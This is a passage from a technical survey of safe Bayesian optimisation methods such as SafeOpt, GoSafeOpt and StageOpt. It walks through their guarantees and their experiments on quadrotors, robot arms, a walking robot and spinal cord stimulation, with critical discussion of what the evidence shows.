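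This result needs a much richer seed than SafeOpt's, because the random trials must provide enough information about $g$ to certify the best setting, however far away it is. For a linear constraint in $d$ dimensions, a seed of $d$ suitably different settings is enough. For a squared exponential kernel, the number required is of order $(d+\ln(T/\varepsilon))^d$. In return, SGP-UCB's guarantee is relative to the best setting anywhere in the range that clears the threshold by $\varepsilon$, even if an unsafe dip separates that setting from the seed. Losalka and Scarlett judge that expanding the safe set in one shot suits only simple or extremely smooth constraints.

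Amani and colleagues showed the dependence on the seed clearly in simulations of 500 rounds on 30 random problems with 100 settings each. They compared SGP-UCB with the version of SafeOpt for several constraints and with StageOpt, a variant that first expands the safe set and then optimises within it. With a large seed, SGP-UCB had the lowest regret of the three. With a small seed, it performed poorly because it could not learn enough to leave the seed. StageOpt did comparatively well with a medium seed. A version of SGP-UCB without the opening phase had almost linear regret throughout. Instead of using the $T'$ from their theorem, the researchers ended the opening phase when the safe set had stopped growing for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most.

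Losalka and Scarlett get low regret by using a different kind of knowledge, that risk always rises with one variable. Their main example is a trial of two drugs in which toxicity $g$ increases with the dose $s$ of one drug and must stay below a limit, while the benefit $f$ may rise and fall. They assume that $s=0$ is safe whatever the dose of the second drug. For each dose of the second drug, the safe doses of the first therefore form one unbroken range starting at zero. Because no unsafe region separates a safe setting from these known safe starting points, regret can be measured against the best safe setting overall.

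Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses this structure to avoid pointless expansion. It discards a dose of the second drug once even the most optimistic estimate for it falls short of a result it can already count on. It raises the first dose only where the higher dose might bring a better result than the best one so far. The regret then satisfies

$$R_T=O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{L_f}{L'_g}\Big)\Big(\beta^g_T\sqrt{T\gamma^g_T}+\beta^f_T\sqrt{T\gamma^f_T}\Big)\right),$$

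with separate values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for benefit and toxicity. Here $L_f$ is the fastest rate at which the benefit can rise with $s$, and $L'_g$ is the slowest rate at which toxicity rises. Their ratio converts uncertainty about toxicity into lost benefit. If toxicity is uncertain by 0.01 and rises by at least 0.1 per unit of dose, the highest safe dose is uncertain by up to 0.1 units. If the benefit can rise by 2 per unit, stopping short of that dose may cost up to 0.2. When toxicity barely changes with dose, the learner can hardly tell where the limit lies, and Losalka and Scarlett argue that some assumption on these rates is unavoidable in general.

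In a simulated trial with two drugs, M-SafeOpt tested no unsafe dose and its average regret fell towards zero. The version of SafeOpt for several constraints kept testing poor doses near the safety limit, so its average regret did not fall in the same way. It did well when scored only on the best dose it had found for each level of the second drug, a measure much closer to what SafeOpt's theorem guarantees. For systems that move through states, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has since proved that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes while the safety constraint holds throughout learning.

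## Tuning a quadrotor without a crash

A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, is a harder test for SafeOpt than film ratings or random functions, because a bad setting can make it crash. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with a proprietary on-board controller. They had no model of that controller or of the system's time delays, so they could not calculate good settings in advance.

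### Two gains and a five-second flight

The on-board controller brings the drone to a requested tilt. SafeOpt tuned a second controller, which decides what tilt to request. For one horizontal direction, its rule was

$$u_k=k_1(x_k-r_k)+k_2\dot x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the drone's position at time step $k$, $r_k$ the target position, $\dot x_k$ the velocity and $u_k$ the requested tilt. The gain $k_1$ determines how hard the drone tilts towards its target, and $k_2$ damps its speed. Overhead cameras tracked the drone, and separate controllers handled its height, heading and other horizontal direction.

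In each trial, the drone flew for five seconds with one pair of gains while its target moved by one metre. The score combined penalties for distance from the target, velocity, tilt, rotation and control effort over 350 time steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used this score in the safety constraint, $C(a)-0.95\,C(a_0)\ge0$, where $C$ is the score, $a$ the gains on trial and $a_0$ the initial gains. If the score is positive, this allows performance to fall by up to 5%. However, the paper defines $C$ as a negative cost, which would make the initial gains themselves unsafe. The text makes clear that the limit should lie slightly below the initial performance, because a limit equal to it would leave no margin for certifying neighbouring settings.

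The performance limit was a substitute for a direct test of stability. Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable controller usually scores much worse if the flight lasts long enough. An instability that takes longer than five seconds to develop could still go undetected.

The safe seed was a single pair of gains, −0.4 and −0.4, at which the drone flew poorly but stably. Lowering the gains further would have made it unstable. In robotics, engineers can often find such a starting point from simulation or experience. The search covered 10,000 combinations, each gain ranging between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause crashes and which an engineer would normally exclude.

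### Expansion without a Lipschitz constant

For the drone, a Lipschitz constant would have been one more number to guess, although the kernel already describes how quickly performance can change. The modified algorithm therefore drops it and certifies each setting only from its own lower confidence bound:

$$S_n=\{a\in\mathcal A:\ l_n(a)\ge J_{\min}\}.$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the list of settings, $l_n(a)$ is the lower bound at trial $n$, and $J_{\min}$ is the safety threshold. The definition of the potential maximisers stays the same.

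Potential expanders need a new definition because the old one used the Lipschitz constant. To test a safe setting, the algorithm temporarily adds an imaginary, noise-free result there, equal to the setting's upper confidence bound. It then recomputes the model and counts the settings outside the safe set whose lower bounds now reach the threshold. If there is at least one, the original setting is a potential expander, because a trial there could enlarge the safe set.

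In the earlier Gaussian process example, one trial at setting 0 gave a result of 1, and the model certified settings up to a distance of 0.46, where the upper bound was 1.78. With an imaginary result of 1.78 at 0.46, the lower bound stays above zero up to about 1.61, so setting 0.46 is a potential expander. The algorithm then deletes the imaginary result, and only a real trial can enlarge the safe set. If a trial there gave 0.89, the model's prediction, and noise were negligible, the safe set would extend only to about 0.97.

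Recomputing the model for every safe setting is slow, but the algorithm needs only the most uncertain candidate. It therefore checks settings from most to least uncertain and stops at the first expander. It can also skip any setting that is less uncertain than the most uncertain potential maximiser. In the later experiments, a regular laptop took well under a second to choose each trial.

Dropping the Lipschitz constant preserves the safety proof, because a setting whose lower bound reaches the threshold is still safe if the confidence bounds hold everywhere. The change removes the proof that the search will find the reachable optimum, however. That proof used the constant to define which settings are reachable and relied on certified settings staying certified. The modified algorithm uses only the latest confidence interval, so a surprising result can remove a setting from the safe set.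 Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that full exploration is difficult to prove for this version. They also fixed $\beta$ at 2 in the flights, so even the safety proof does not strictly cover those flights.

### Thirty flights

The algorithm ran 30 trials, and performance never fell below the limit. It began with several flights using gains close to the initial ones, which established a small safe region. It then spread its trials more widely to enlarge that region, and finally sampled densely around the best gains. The drone moved to its new position slowly and inaccurately with the initial gains, and quickly and smoothly with the final ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues show this improvement in plots of the flights but do not give a percentage.

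They compare this run with ordinary Bayesian optimisation by argument, without flying it. GP-UCB would have started at gains of 0.1 and 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable. The argument is convincing for the range of gains they chose. But an engineer could have avoided that particular crash by leaving out the positive gains, and the experiment does not show how often GP-UCB would fail in the remaining range.

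### A crash within the performance limit

In their second paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a more capable nonlinear controller. It first calculates the acceleration the drone needs,

$$\ddot x_c=\frac{e}{\tau^2}+\frac{2\zeta\,\dot e}{\tau},$$

and then the tilt that produces it. Here $e$ is the gap between the desired and actual positions, and $\dot e$ the gap between the desired and actual velocities. SafeOpt tuned the time constant $\tau$, which sets how quickly the drone should respond, and the damping ratio $\zeta$, which limits overshoot. The seed was $\tau=0.9$ and $\zeta=0.8$. The task was still a one-metre step in five seconds, but the score now measured only the root-mean-square distance from the target, with no penalty for rotation or control effort.

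When the only safety limit was on this score, the algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3. At the start of a one-metre step, the formula gives a target acceleration of about 1.2 metres per second squared when $\tau$ is 0.9, and about 11.1 when it is 0.3, which is more than the acceleration of gravity. Such low time constants also amplify measurement noise. The researchers stopped the run after the first serious crash.

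The failure had two causes. The score rewarded fast movement and did not fall as the drone came close to losing control. When the drone did lose control, performance dropped abruptly, which violated the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption. In the earlier experiment, the score had penalised rotation and control effort, so dangerous gains lowered the score before they caused a crash. A safe exploration algorithm constrains only the quantity it is given, and here that quantity was a poor measure of danger.

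### Several safety constraints

The remedy was to measure danger separately. A quadrotor close to losing control tends to oscillate, so the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on its peak angular velocity $\omega_{x,k}$:

$$g_2(a)=0.5-\max_k|\omega_{x,k}|\ge0.$$

The extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, models performance and each safety constraint with its own Gaussian process. If performance and a constraint tend to vary together, the user can link their models through a shared kernel component, so that a measurement of one also gives information about the other. Without a Lipschitz constant, the safe set is

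$$S_n=S_0\cup\{a\in\mathcal A:\ l_n^i(a)\ge0\ \text{ for every constraint } i\}.$$

One failed constraint is enough to exclude a setting, however well it does on the others. The seed $S_0$ always remains in the set.

Each flight now provides several measurements, and the algorithm chooses the potential maximiser or expander with the greatest uncertainty in any of the modelled functions. These uncertainties can have different units, and 0.1 metres is not directly comparable with 0.1 radians per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or dividing each uncertainty by the typical size of its function. Otherwise, the function with the largest values could determine nearly every trial.

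With a Lipschitz constant, SafeOpt-MC keeps both parts of SafeOpt's guarantee, and the safety part covers every constraint. However, the bound on the number of trials is larger. With $q$ constraints, each trial yields $q+1$ measurements, so the bound uses the maximum information gain from $(q+1)n$ measurements instead of $n$. Thirty flights with two constraints would count as 90 measurements. The confidence bounds must also hold for all functions at once, which requires a larger $\beta$.

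On the drone, the extra constraint made SafeOpt-MC stop reducing the time constant before the angular velocity exceeded its limit, and try higher damping ratios instead. More damping made slightly smaller time constants safe, and the best settings combined the two. The margin was narrow because the drone could hardly complete the step with a peak angular velocity below 0.4 radians per second.

The researchers then had the drone follow a target around a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second. They limited the root-mean-square distance from the target to 0.2 metres and applied the earlier angular velocity limit to rotation about both horizontal axes. With the initial settings, the drone lagged behind the target and flew too small a circle. SafeOpt-MC found smaller time constants that corrected this, without trying any settings that broke either limit.

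### From slow circles to fast ones

The best settings for a slow circle may be dangerous at a higher speed. Restarting the optimisation at each speed would require a new safe seed and many more flights. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead treat speed as a context, a variable that affects the outcome but that the optimiser does not choose. Battery level and weather could be contexts too.

The model includes the context by multiplying two kernels:

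$$k\big((a,z),(a',z')\big)=k_a(a,a')\,k_z(z,z').$$

The first kernel compares the controller settings $a$ and $a'$, and the second compares the speeds $z$ and $z'$. A result from one flight is therefore most informative about flights with similar settings at a similar speed. With the kernel and length scale used on the drone, the expected correlation between results for the same settings at two speeds is about 0.85 when the speeds differ by 0.1 metres per second, 0.48 when they differ by 0.25, and 0.03 when they differ by 0.8.

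Data from circles at 1 metre per second can therefore certify settings at a slightly higher speed, but give almost no information about 1.8 metres per second. The researchers raised the speed in steps, each time choosing the highest speed at which the model could certify at least one setting. The certified settings were the safe seed for the new speed, and flights there provided the data for the next increase. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second this way while staying within the limits. The best time constant was larger at this speed, so the controller had to be less aggressive. The motors had reached their physical limits, and any further increase in speed would have broken the limit on distance from the target.

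The theorem for contexts assumes that the safe set is non-empty in every context the system meets. The drone experiment satisfied this condition because the researchers chose each speed after checking that a certified setting existed. The condition can fail when the environment sets the context. Berkenkamp and colleagues let the algorithm stop and ask an expert in such cases, which works between flights but not when the wind changes in mid-air.

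The theorem also does not account for the practical benefit of contexts, which is that correlation between speeds allows knowledge to transfer from one to another. In its formula, flights at other speeds only add measurements, which widen the confidence bounds and raise the number of trials required at the speed of interest. If the kernel overstates the correlation, the model can classify a dangerous setting as safe at a speed the drone has never flown.

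### How much the flights prove

The experiments show that SafeOpt can tune a real flying vehicle in a few dozen trials, with noisy measurements and without a model of the vehicle. They give much weaker evidence about the probability of a violation. If 30 flights were independent and equally risky, 30 safe results would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a violation rate of up to about 9.5% per flight. But flights within a run are not independent or equally risky, because each depends on the results before it. SafeOpt's guarantee covers a whole run, so the 30 flights count as only one test of that guarantee.

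This single crash is informative because it had an identifiable cause that could recur on other machines. The successful runs after it depended on the researchers knowing that rapid rotation is a warning sign. On a less familiar machine, it might take another crash to learn what the warning signs are.

Stenger and colleagues class quadrotors as laboratory demonstrators, which account for 26 of the 110 hardware studies in their review. They say such tests mainly show that a method works on hardware in principle. The drone flew indoors under overhead cameras, and conditions stayed largely the same within each run. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) presents a method that discards old data when it detects a change in conditions. SafeOpt would otherwise keep using measurements that no longer describe the system. In one test, the quadcopter flies a figure eight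 and the researchers change the gains of its attitude controller partway through. Gains from the manufacturer's firmware serve as a safe backup.

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) questions how efficiently SafeOpt uses its trials, since it expands the safe set in all directions, even towards settings already known to be poor. The paper reports that more directed methods performed at least as well as SafeOpt on two synthetic problems and a quadcopter tuning task.

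Berkenkamp and colleagues consider their algorithm mostly suitable for problems with few parameters, and each of their experiments tuned only two. The first experiment used a grid of 100 values per gain, or 10,000 combinations. With six parameters, the same grid would have a trillion combinations, and choosing a suitable kernel would also be harder.

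## A pendulum and a robot arm whose safe settings are not connected

SafeOpt, which tuned the quadrotor, cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it can miss the best setting when the safe settings form separate regions, or islands. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, give a simple simulated example. Leaving out noise, the state $s$ of their system changes at each step according to

$$s_{k+1}=1.01\sqrt{|s_k|}-0.2\sqrt{|a\,s_k|},$$

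where $a$ is a control setting between −6 and 5. The state starts at 0 and has to stay within 0.9 of it. With $a=0$, the slightest disturbance sends the state towards 1.02, which breaks the limit. The formula depends only on the size of $a$, not on its sign, so there are safe settings on both sides of zero. The state settles at about 0.32 with $a=5$ and at about 0.27 with $a=-6$. The goal is to keep it as close to 0 as possible, which makes −6 the best setting. If SafeOpt starts from a positive seed, its reachable optimum is 5.

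### Handing over before a failure

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that SafeOpt treats a violation as instantaneous, with no chance to intervene once a trial has begun. But a robot's trial lasts for seconds, and a bad controller usually takes some of that time to cause damage. The GoSafe algorithm uses this time to test settings that it cannot certify as safe in advance. If the run starts to go wrong, a backup policy takes over, so the trial stays within the limits even if the setting is unsafe.

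For this to work, GoSafe must know from which states each backup policy can recover. It therefore judges safety for pairs, each made up of a controller setting $a$ and a starting state $x_0$. The safety value of a pair is the worst value reached at any moment of the run,

$$g(a,x_0)=\min_{t\ge0}\bar g(x(t)),$$

where $\bar g$ is the safety margin in a single state, such as the distance to an obstacle.

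GoSafe begins with a SafeOpt search from the normal starting state. When continuing that search would bring no further gain, it runs controllers from other starting states that it can certify as safe. These runs teach it a recovery region, which is the set of states from which at least one known setting keeps the system safe. It tries settings outside the safe set only after this step. During such a run, it compares each measured state with the border of the recovery region. If the state reaches the border, GoSafe switches to a setting that is safe from there. If the run finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds the new setting to the safe set and starts a SafeOpt search around it.

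The order matters because a small recovery region would force GoSafe to stop most of its new trials. The setting in a stopped trial may still be safe, since the run might have turned back by itself. GoSafe therefore keeps a list of stopped trials and allows each one again if the recovery region later grows past the point where GoSafe intervened.

GoSafe requires more equipment and more knowledge than SafeOpt, which needs only a measurement of performance and of each constraint after each trial. GoSafe needs measurements of the state throughout the run, a computer that can check them fast enough, and a controller that can change its settings mid-run. The measured state must also include everything that affects what happens next. If a motor weakens as it heats up and the state leaves out its temperature, a backup policy that worked from one position with a cold motor may fail from the same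 position with a hot one.

### The Furuta pendulum

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor rotates. The controller has to keep the pole upright. They tuned two gains, one for the angle of the pole and one for the angle of the arm, and required both angles to stay within 90 degrees of their targets. They received measurements of the system's state 50 times a second, well below the 1,000 they describe as typical in robotics.

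The search ran 20 SafeOpt trials in the first safe region, then 100 trials to learn the recovery region. Most of the trials outside the safe set then ended early because the backup policy took over, but one eventually ran to the end and revealed a second safe region. The best controller there scored slightly better than the best in the first region, and the pole never dropped in any run of the full algorithm.

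Constrained Bayesian optimisation found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another. The first run had 10 failures and the second had 7. It was faster partly because its kernel had a length scale ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety requirement. Still, GoSafe used more than 100 extra trials for a small improvement, which makes sense only when dropping the pole would do serious damage or the other safe region might contain a much better controller.

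### Recovery points from ordinary runs

GoSafe divides the range of possible states into a grid and deliberately explores it. With 20 values for each state variable, three variables give 8,000 grid points and six give 64 million. Sukhija and colleagues consider this approach difficult with more than three state variables. The position and velocity of a robot arm's hand alone make six.

Their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, avoids the grid by saving the states that safe runs pass through anyway. Suppose a run with setting $a$ was safe throughout and passed through state $x$. If the system's future depends only on its current state, $a$ would keep it safe from $x$ onwards, however it had arrived there. Each measured state in a safe run, together with the setting used, therefore becomes a recovery point. In the arm experiments, one run typically added 50 to 100 of them.

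When GoSafeOpt tries a setting outside the safe set, it lets the run continue from state $x$ only if some recovery point $(a_s,x_s)$ satisfies

$$l_n(a_s)\ \ge\ L_x\big(\lVert x-x_s\rVert+\Xi\big)$$

for every constraint. Here $l_n(a_s)$ is the lower confidence bound on the safety value of the stored setting. $L_x$ limits how fast the safety value can change with the state, and $\Xi$ limits how far the state can move before the next measurement.

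Suppose the lower bound for a stored setting guarantees that an arm stays 10 cm from a wall. This clearance changes by at most 2 cm for each centimetre between states, and the arm can move at most 1 cm between checks. The new run may then stray up to 4 cm from the recovery point, since $2\times(4+1)=10$. At 4.5 cm the condition fails, and GoSafeOpt switches to the stored setting with the largest remaining margin unless another recovery point satisfies the condition.

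The term $\Xi$ makes the handover safe. If the condition held at the previous check, some backup policy had enough margin for one more interval of movement. The state moves by at most $\Xi$ between checks, so if the condition fails at the next one, that policy can still keep the system within the limit. The check requires little more than computing distances to stored states, so it can run during a fast movement.

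Too few local trials can leave GoSafeOpt without the recovery points it needs. In the simulated example with settings from −6 to 5, alternating one local trial with up to ten global ones left the search stuck at a poor setting. The search found the better safe region sooner with five local trials at a time than with ten. All runs in this test were safe.

### When the global optimum is guaranteed

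GoSafeOpt keeps SafeOpt's form of safety guarantee and extends it to every moment of every experiment. It also finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe setting overall, but only if that best setting is discoverable. It is discoverable if some setting on its island produces a run that stays close to recovery points from start to finish, and ordinary safe expansion from there can reach the optimum.

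The settings may thus lie in separate regions, but the movements they produce must overlap. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this often holds in practice because good controllers tend to pass through similar states. Their argument is plausible for an arm that has to follow a given path, but weaker when the best solution is a different kind of movement, such as swinging an object instead of lifting it, because the backup policy would interrupt every attempt.

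Both guarantees need more assumptions than SafeOpt's. The user must know $L_x$ and $\Xi$ as well as the earlier bounds on the function's complexity and rate of change. The complexity bound alone is a serious difficulty. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that it is still unclear how to obtain the RKHS norm of an unknown function reliably, and proposes estimating it from data. The safety constraint must also depend on the worst moment of a run. If the limit applies to a total, such as the wear on a gearbox, the new controller and the backup policy can each stay within the limit while their combined total exceeds it.

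In their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues used a quicker check that compares the state with only some of the recovery points. It can interrupt runs that the full check would allow, and with it the method is no longer guaranteed to find the global optimum.

### The robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, first in simulation and then on the real machine. On the two path-following tasks, they compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for tuning more settings.

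| Task | Tuned settings | State variables | Runs | Trials per run | Safe trials, GoSafeOpt | Safe trials, SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point, simulated | 2 | 6 | 20 | 200 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Following a path, simulated | 4 | 7 | 20 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Following a path near a wall, real | 3 | 6 | 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The reaching task gives the clearest evidence about separate safe regions, because the researchers could test a whole grid of settings in simulation and confirm that one existed. GoSafeOpt found that region and came within 0.007 of the best score on the grid. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, but it had little to gain because the seed was already close to the best setting in its own region.

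The rate of 99.9% means about four unsafe trials in 4,000. All of them happened during the local search, where GoSafeOpt works like SafeOpt, and none during a global trial with a backup policy ready. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started on the second island. They used a $\beta$ of 4 and suggest a larger value for users who want to avoid all violations, although this slows the search.

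In the simulated path-following task, GoSafeOpt again found better settings than the SafeOpt baseline. Constrained Bayesian optimisation performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

On the real arm, the three settings scaled its stiffness in three directions. A value of 1 matched the manufacturer's controller. The search started from a seed of 0.6 in each direction and could go up to 1.2. After 50 trials, GoSafeOpt's controller tracked the path considerably better than SafeOptSwarm's. GoSafeOpt chose the maximum of 1.2 in two directions, and this stiffer controller also tracked the path more closely than the manufacturer's. In one global trial, the arm moved towards the wall until the backup policy took over and steered it away.

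The researchers could not show that the real arm's safe settings formed separate regions. GoSafeOpt may have outperformed SafeOptSwarm only because it could jump ahead to settings that SafeOptSwarm would have reached with more trials. Saving trials is still useful on hardware, where they are slow, but GoSafeOpt was designed to reach safe regions that are disconnected from the starting one.

### A walking robot with several gaits

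In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints and therefore 24 state variables. They tuned the feedback gains that correct differences between the joints' planned and actual movement. The best gains depend on the gait, so they made the gait a context, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done with the quadrotor's speed. The robot learned to trot and then to crawl.

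The safety constraint limited the error in following the planned joint angles at every moment of the run and did not include falling. A large tracking error is a reasonable warning of a fall, but a robot can also fall while its joints accurately follow a bad plan.

In simulation, with ten random seeds, neither GoSafeOpt nor SafeOpt broke the limit. GP-UCB broke it in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. On the trot, GoSafeOpt improved faster than SafeOpt and performed nearly as well as GP-UCB. On the crawl, the versions that could use data from the trot did better than those that started without it, and GoSafeOpt with contexts did best.

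On the real robot, GoSafeOpt found good gains for both gaits in 50 learning steps. Widmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds and saw no constraint violations, but they report no hardware comparison with SafeOpt. With the tuned gains, the robot recovered from pushes and kept its balance with socks on its feet, disturbances that often made it crash with the initial gains.

The study used very wide confidence bounds, with a reported $\beta$ of 16. Its takeover rule was less strict and used an assumed probability distribution for how far the robot could stray from a recovery point and still recover, with adjustable thresholds. Widmer and colleagues warn that a wrong choice here can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it.

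### Failures too fast for a takeover

A takeover can prevent a failure only if the failure is visible in the measured state at least one check before it becomes unavoidable. The pendulum's computer took 50 measurements a second, so its checks were 20 milliseconds apart. In that time, the lean of a uniform 20 cm pole falling freely from near upright grows by about 19%, so there are several chances to catch it. The real arm reported its state 250 times a second, but GoSafeOpt checked it only 100 times a second. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 1 cm between those checks.

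If the user sets $\Xi$ correctly, a system that is too fast stops the search without causing an accident. In the example with 10 cm of clearance, suppose the arm could move 5 cm between checks. The permitted distance from a recovery point would then be zero, and the backup policy would interrupt any run that departed from a known one. Setting $\Xi$ too low is dangerous. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating it from a simulator or from controlled experiments, such as ones using the safe initial policy. But if that policy is cautious and barely moves the robot, the user learns little about how fast an aggressive one could move it. Estimating $\Xi$ from the motors' maximum speed and force would be safer.

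Collisions are harder to catch in time, because the forces between stiff parts can peak within a few milliseconds of contact. The arm avoided this problem by keeping its distance from a wall whose position the researchers knew. With an unexpected obstacle, the measured state might look normal until the impact. Vibration can also be too fast, since a motor that oscillates 200 times a second completes two cycles between checks made 100 times a second. Widmer and colleagues penalised vibration in the walking robot's performance score, but their safety constraint did not directly protect against it.

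In some trials, it is also impossible to intervene. Once a patient has swallowed a drug, for example, a backup policy cannot take back the dose or undo its effects.

Recovery points can go out of date, like the old measurements that the method in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* discards, so a backup policy that works today may fail on the same machine later. If a joint wears out, a stored setting may no longer stop the arm within the same distance, and GoSafeOpt would not detect this until it used the backup policy in an emergency.

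## Spinal cord stimulation in patients

Spinal cord stimulation suits SafeOpt's approach of testing only settings already certified as safe, because a patient may feel a painful electrical pulse before anyone can intervene. In robotics there can be time to intervene, as when an arm switches to a backup policy before it hits a wall.

In epidural stimulation, surgeons implant an array of electrodes just outside the membrane around the spinal cord. Current flows between contacts that act as cathodes and anodes, activating nearby nerves. This can help people with spinal cord injuries regain some movement. The aim is to find a stimulation pattern that produces a strong, useful response without pain or other harm.

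If each of 32 contacts can be a cathode, an anode or off, there are about 1.9 quadrillion combinations, although most make no medical sense. Even with exactly one cathode and one anode, there are 992. The review *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* also covers frequency, intensity, pulse width and waveform, and attributes much of the disagreement between published results to differences in these settings. Researchers usually search for settings by hand. *Cervical Spinal Cord Stimulation for Functional Rehabilitation After Spinal Cord Injury*, a review of 31 human and animal studies, reports that they typically raised the amplitude until a muscle responded, while avoiding discomfort and tissue injury.

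### Recorded responses from rats

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 and described spinal stimulation of patients as an application, but their data came from rats with spinal cord injuries. They used recordings of electrical activity in the rats' leg muscles during 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, each described by four numbers that gave the positions of its cathode and anode. They fitted the kernel to these recordings and compared the algorithms on a computer, so no animal received a stimulus that SafeOpt had chosen.

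GP-UCB, which ignores safety, soon chose configurations below the threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and the configurations they tried produced a higher average response than GP-UCB's.

The test did not measure pain separately. Sui and colleagues reasoned that bad configurations hinder rehabilitation and often hurt, so they required the muscle response to stay above a minimum. A configuration that caused a strong but painful contraction would therefore have counted as safe. They also fitted SafeOpt's kernel to recordings from the same experiment, which provided information that would not be available for a new patient.

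### StageOpt: expanding first, optimising afterwards

In patients, safety and benefit usually have to be measured separately, for example with a discomfort score and a grip test. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) proposed the StageOpt algorithm for such cases in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It models the benefit $f$ and each safety function $g_i$ with separate Gaussian processes, and every trial $x_t$ must meet every safety threshold $h_i$, so that $g_i(x_t)\ge h_i$ for all $i$.

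SafeOpt-MC, the version used to tune the quadrotor, compares uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about benefit, which works poorly when the two are on very different scales. StageOpt avoids that comparison by splitting the run into an expansion stage and an optimisation stage.

During expansion, StageOpt builds the safe set as SafeOpt does but tries only potential expanders, starting with the one whose safety is most uncertain. It stops expanding when no expander's confidence interval is wider than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$, or after a fixed number of trials. It then uses GP-UCB to maximise the benefit within the safe set. Another optimiser can replace GP-UCB, including one that learns from preferences between settings instead of numerical scores.

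The split can also save the patient effort, because researchers need to ask only about comfort during expansion. If a comfort check took ten seconds and a grip test two minutes, 300 expansion trials would take 50 minutes without the grip tests and almost 11 hours with them. The published pseudocode, however, measures the benefit in every trial. If researchers skip those measurements and the patient withdraws during expansion, they will have found tolerable patterns but have no evidence about which ones help.

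StageOpt's guarantee rests on nearly the same assumptions as SafeOpt's. With high probability, every trial is safe and the expansion stage certifies everything reachable at accuracy $\varepsilon$. The limit on the number of expansion trials has the same form as SafeOpt's limit for its whole search. The optimisation stage then finds a setting within $\zeta$ of the best one in the expanded safe set after at most $Y$ trials, where $Y$ is the smallest positive integer that satisfies

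$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt Y}\Big(B\sqrt{\gamma_Y}+\sigma\sqrt{2\gamma_Y\big(\gamma_Y+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}\Big)\le\zeta .$$

With $B=1$, a noise level of 0.1, $\gamma$ held at 10, $\delta=0.05$ and $\zeta=0.1$, this gives about 75,000 trials, far more than any patient could undergo. The proof bounds the average shortfall over these trials, so at least one must be good enough, but it does not show which one. The theorems also do not show that StageOpt is faster than SafeOpt, because the optimisation trials are added to an expansion bound that is already similar to SafeOpt's total.

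The evidence that StageOpt is faster than SafeOpt comes from simulations. For each test, Sui and colleagues drew 30 combinations of benefit and safety functions on a 25 by 25 grid and ran both algorithms for 100 trials from each of ten safe seeds. They tested one and three safety functions, and a version with preference feedback. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, although the difference was small in the simplest case. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the benefit function, which puts SafeOpt at a disadvantage unless the user rescales the uncertainties.

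They also ran constrained Bayesian optimisation with a permitted violation probability of 0.1% per trial, to limit the risk over 100 trials to 10%. This limit made the method so cautious that it failed to find the best setting.

### One patient and 564 trials

Sui and colleagues then used StageOpt with a patient who had paralysis in all four limbs and was trying to regain the ability to grip. The experiment took 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode, while the researchers searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

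This version learned the benefit from preferences between each pattern and the previous one. A common model for such comparisons gives the probability of preferring pattern $x$ to pattern $x'$ as $1/(1+e^{f(x')-f(x)})$. If $f(x)$ is one unit higher than $f(x')$, this probability is about 73%. The safety functions still need numerical scores, because a patient can prefer one pattern to another even when both are painful.

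StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, the smoothed benefit curve rose clearly above the physician's best choice.

That comparison is weak because StageOpt tried its best patterns late in the ten weeks. If the patient's grip improved through practice or recovery, later patterns would look better even if they were not. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no such improvement. Alternating StageOpt's best pattern with the physician's at the end, without telling the patient which was which, would have shown whether the pattern itself made the difference. The experiment also did not test SafeOpt, so the evidence that StageOpt is faster still comes only from synthetic experiments.

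The safety result is harder to interpret because the paper does not explain how the researchers scored safety. If the trials were independent and equally risky, 564 without a violation would put the violation rate below about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level. But all the trials involved the same person, and another patient may respond very differently to the same pattern. At the same confidence level, one patient without a violation does not rule out violations in up to 95% of patients. The experiment does show that a person can complete hundreds of trials under such an algorithm, and that the search can find patterns worth testing against a physician's choice.

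### Deep brain stimulation, from simulation to patients

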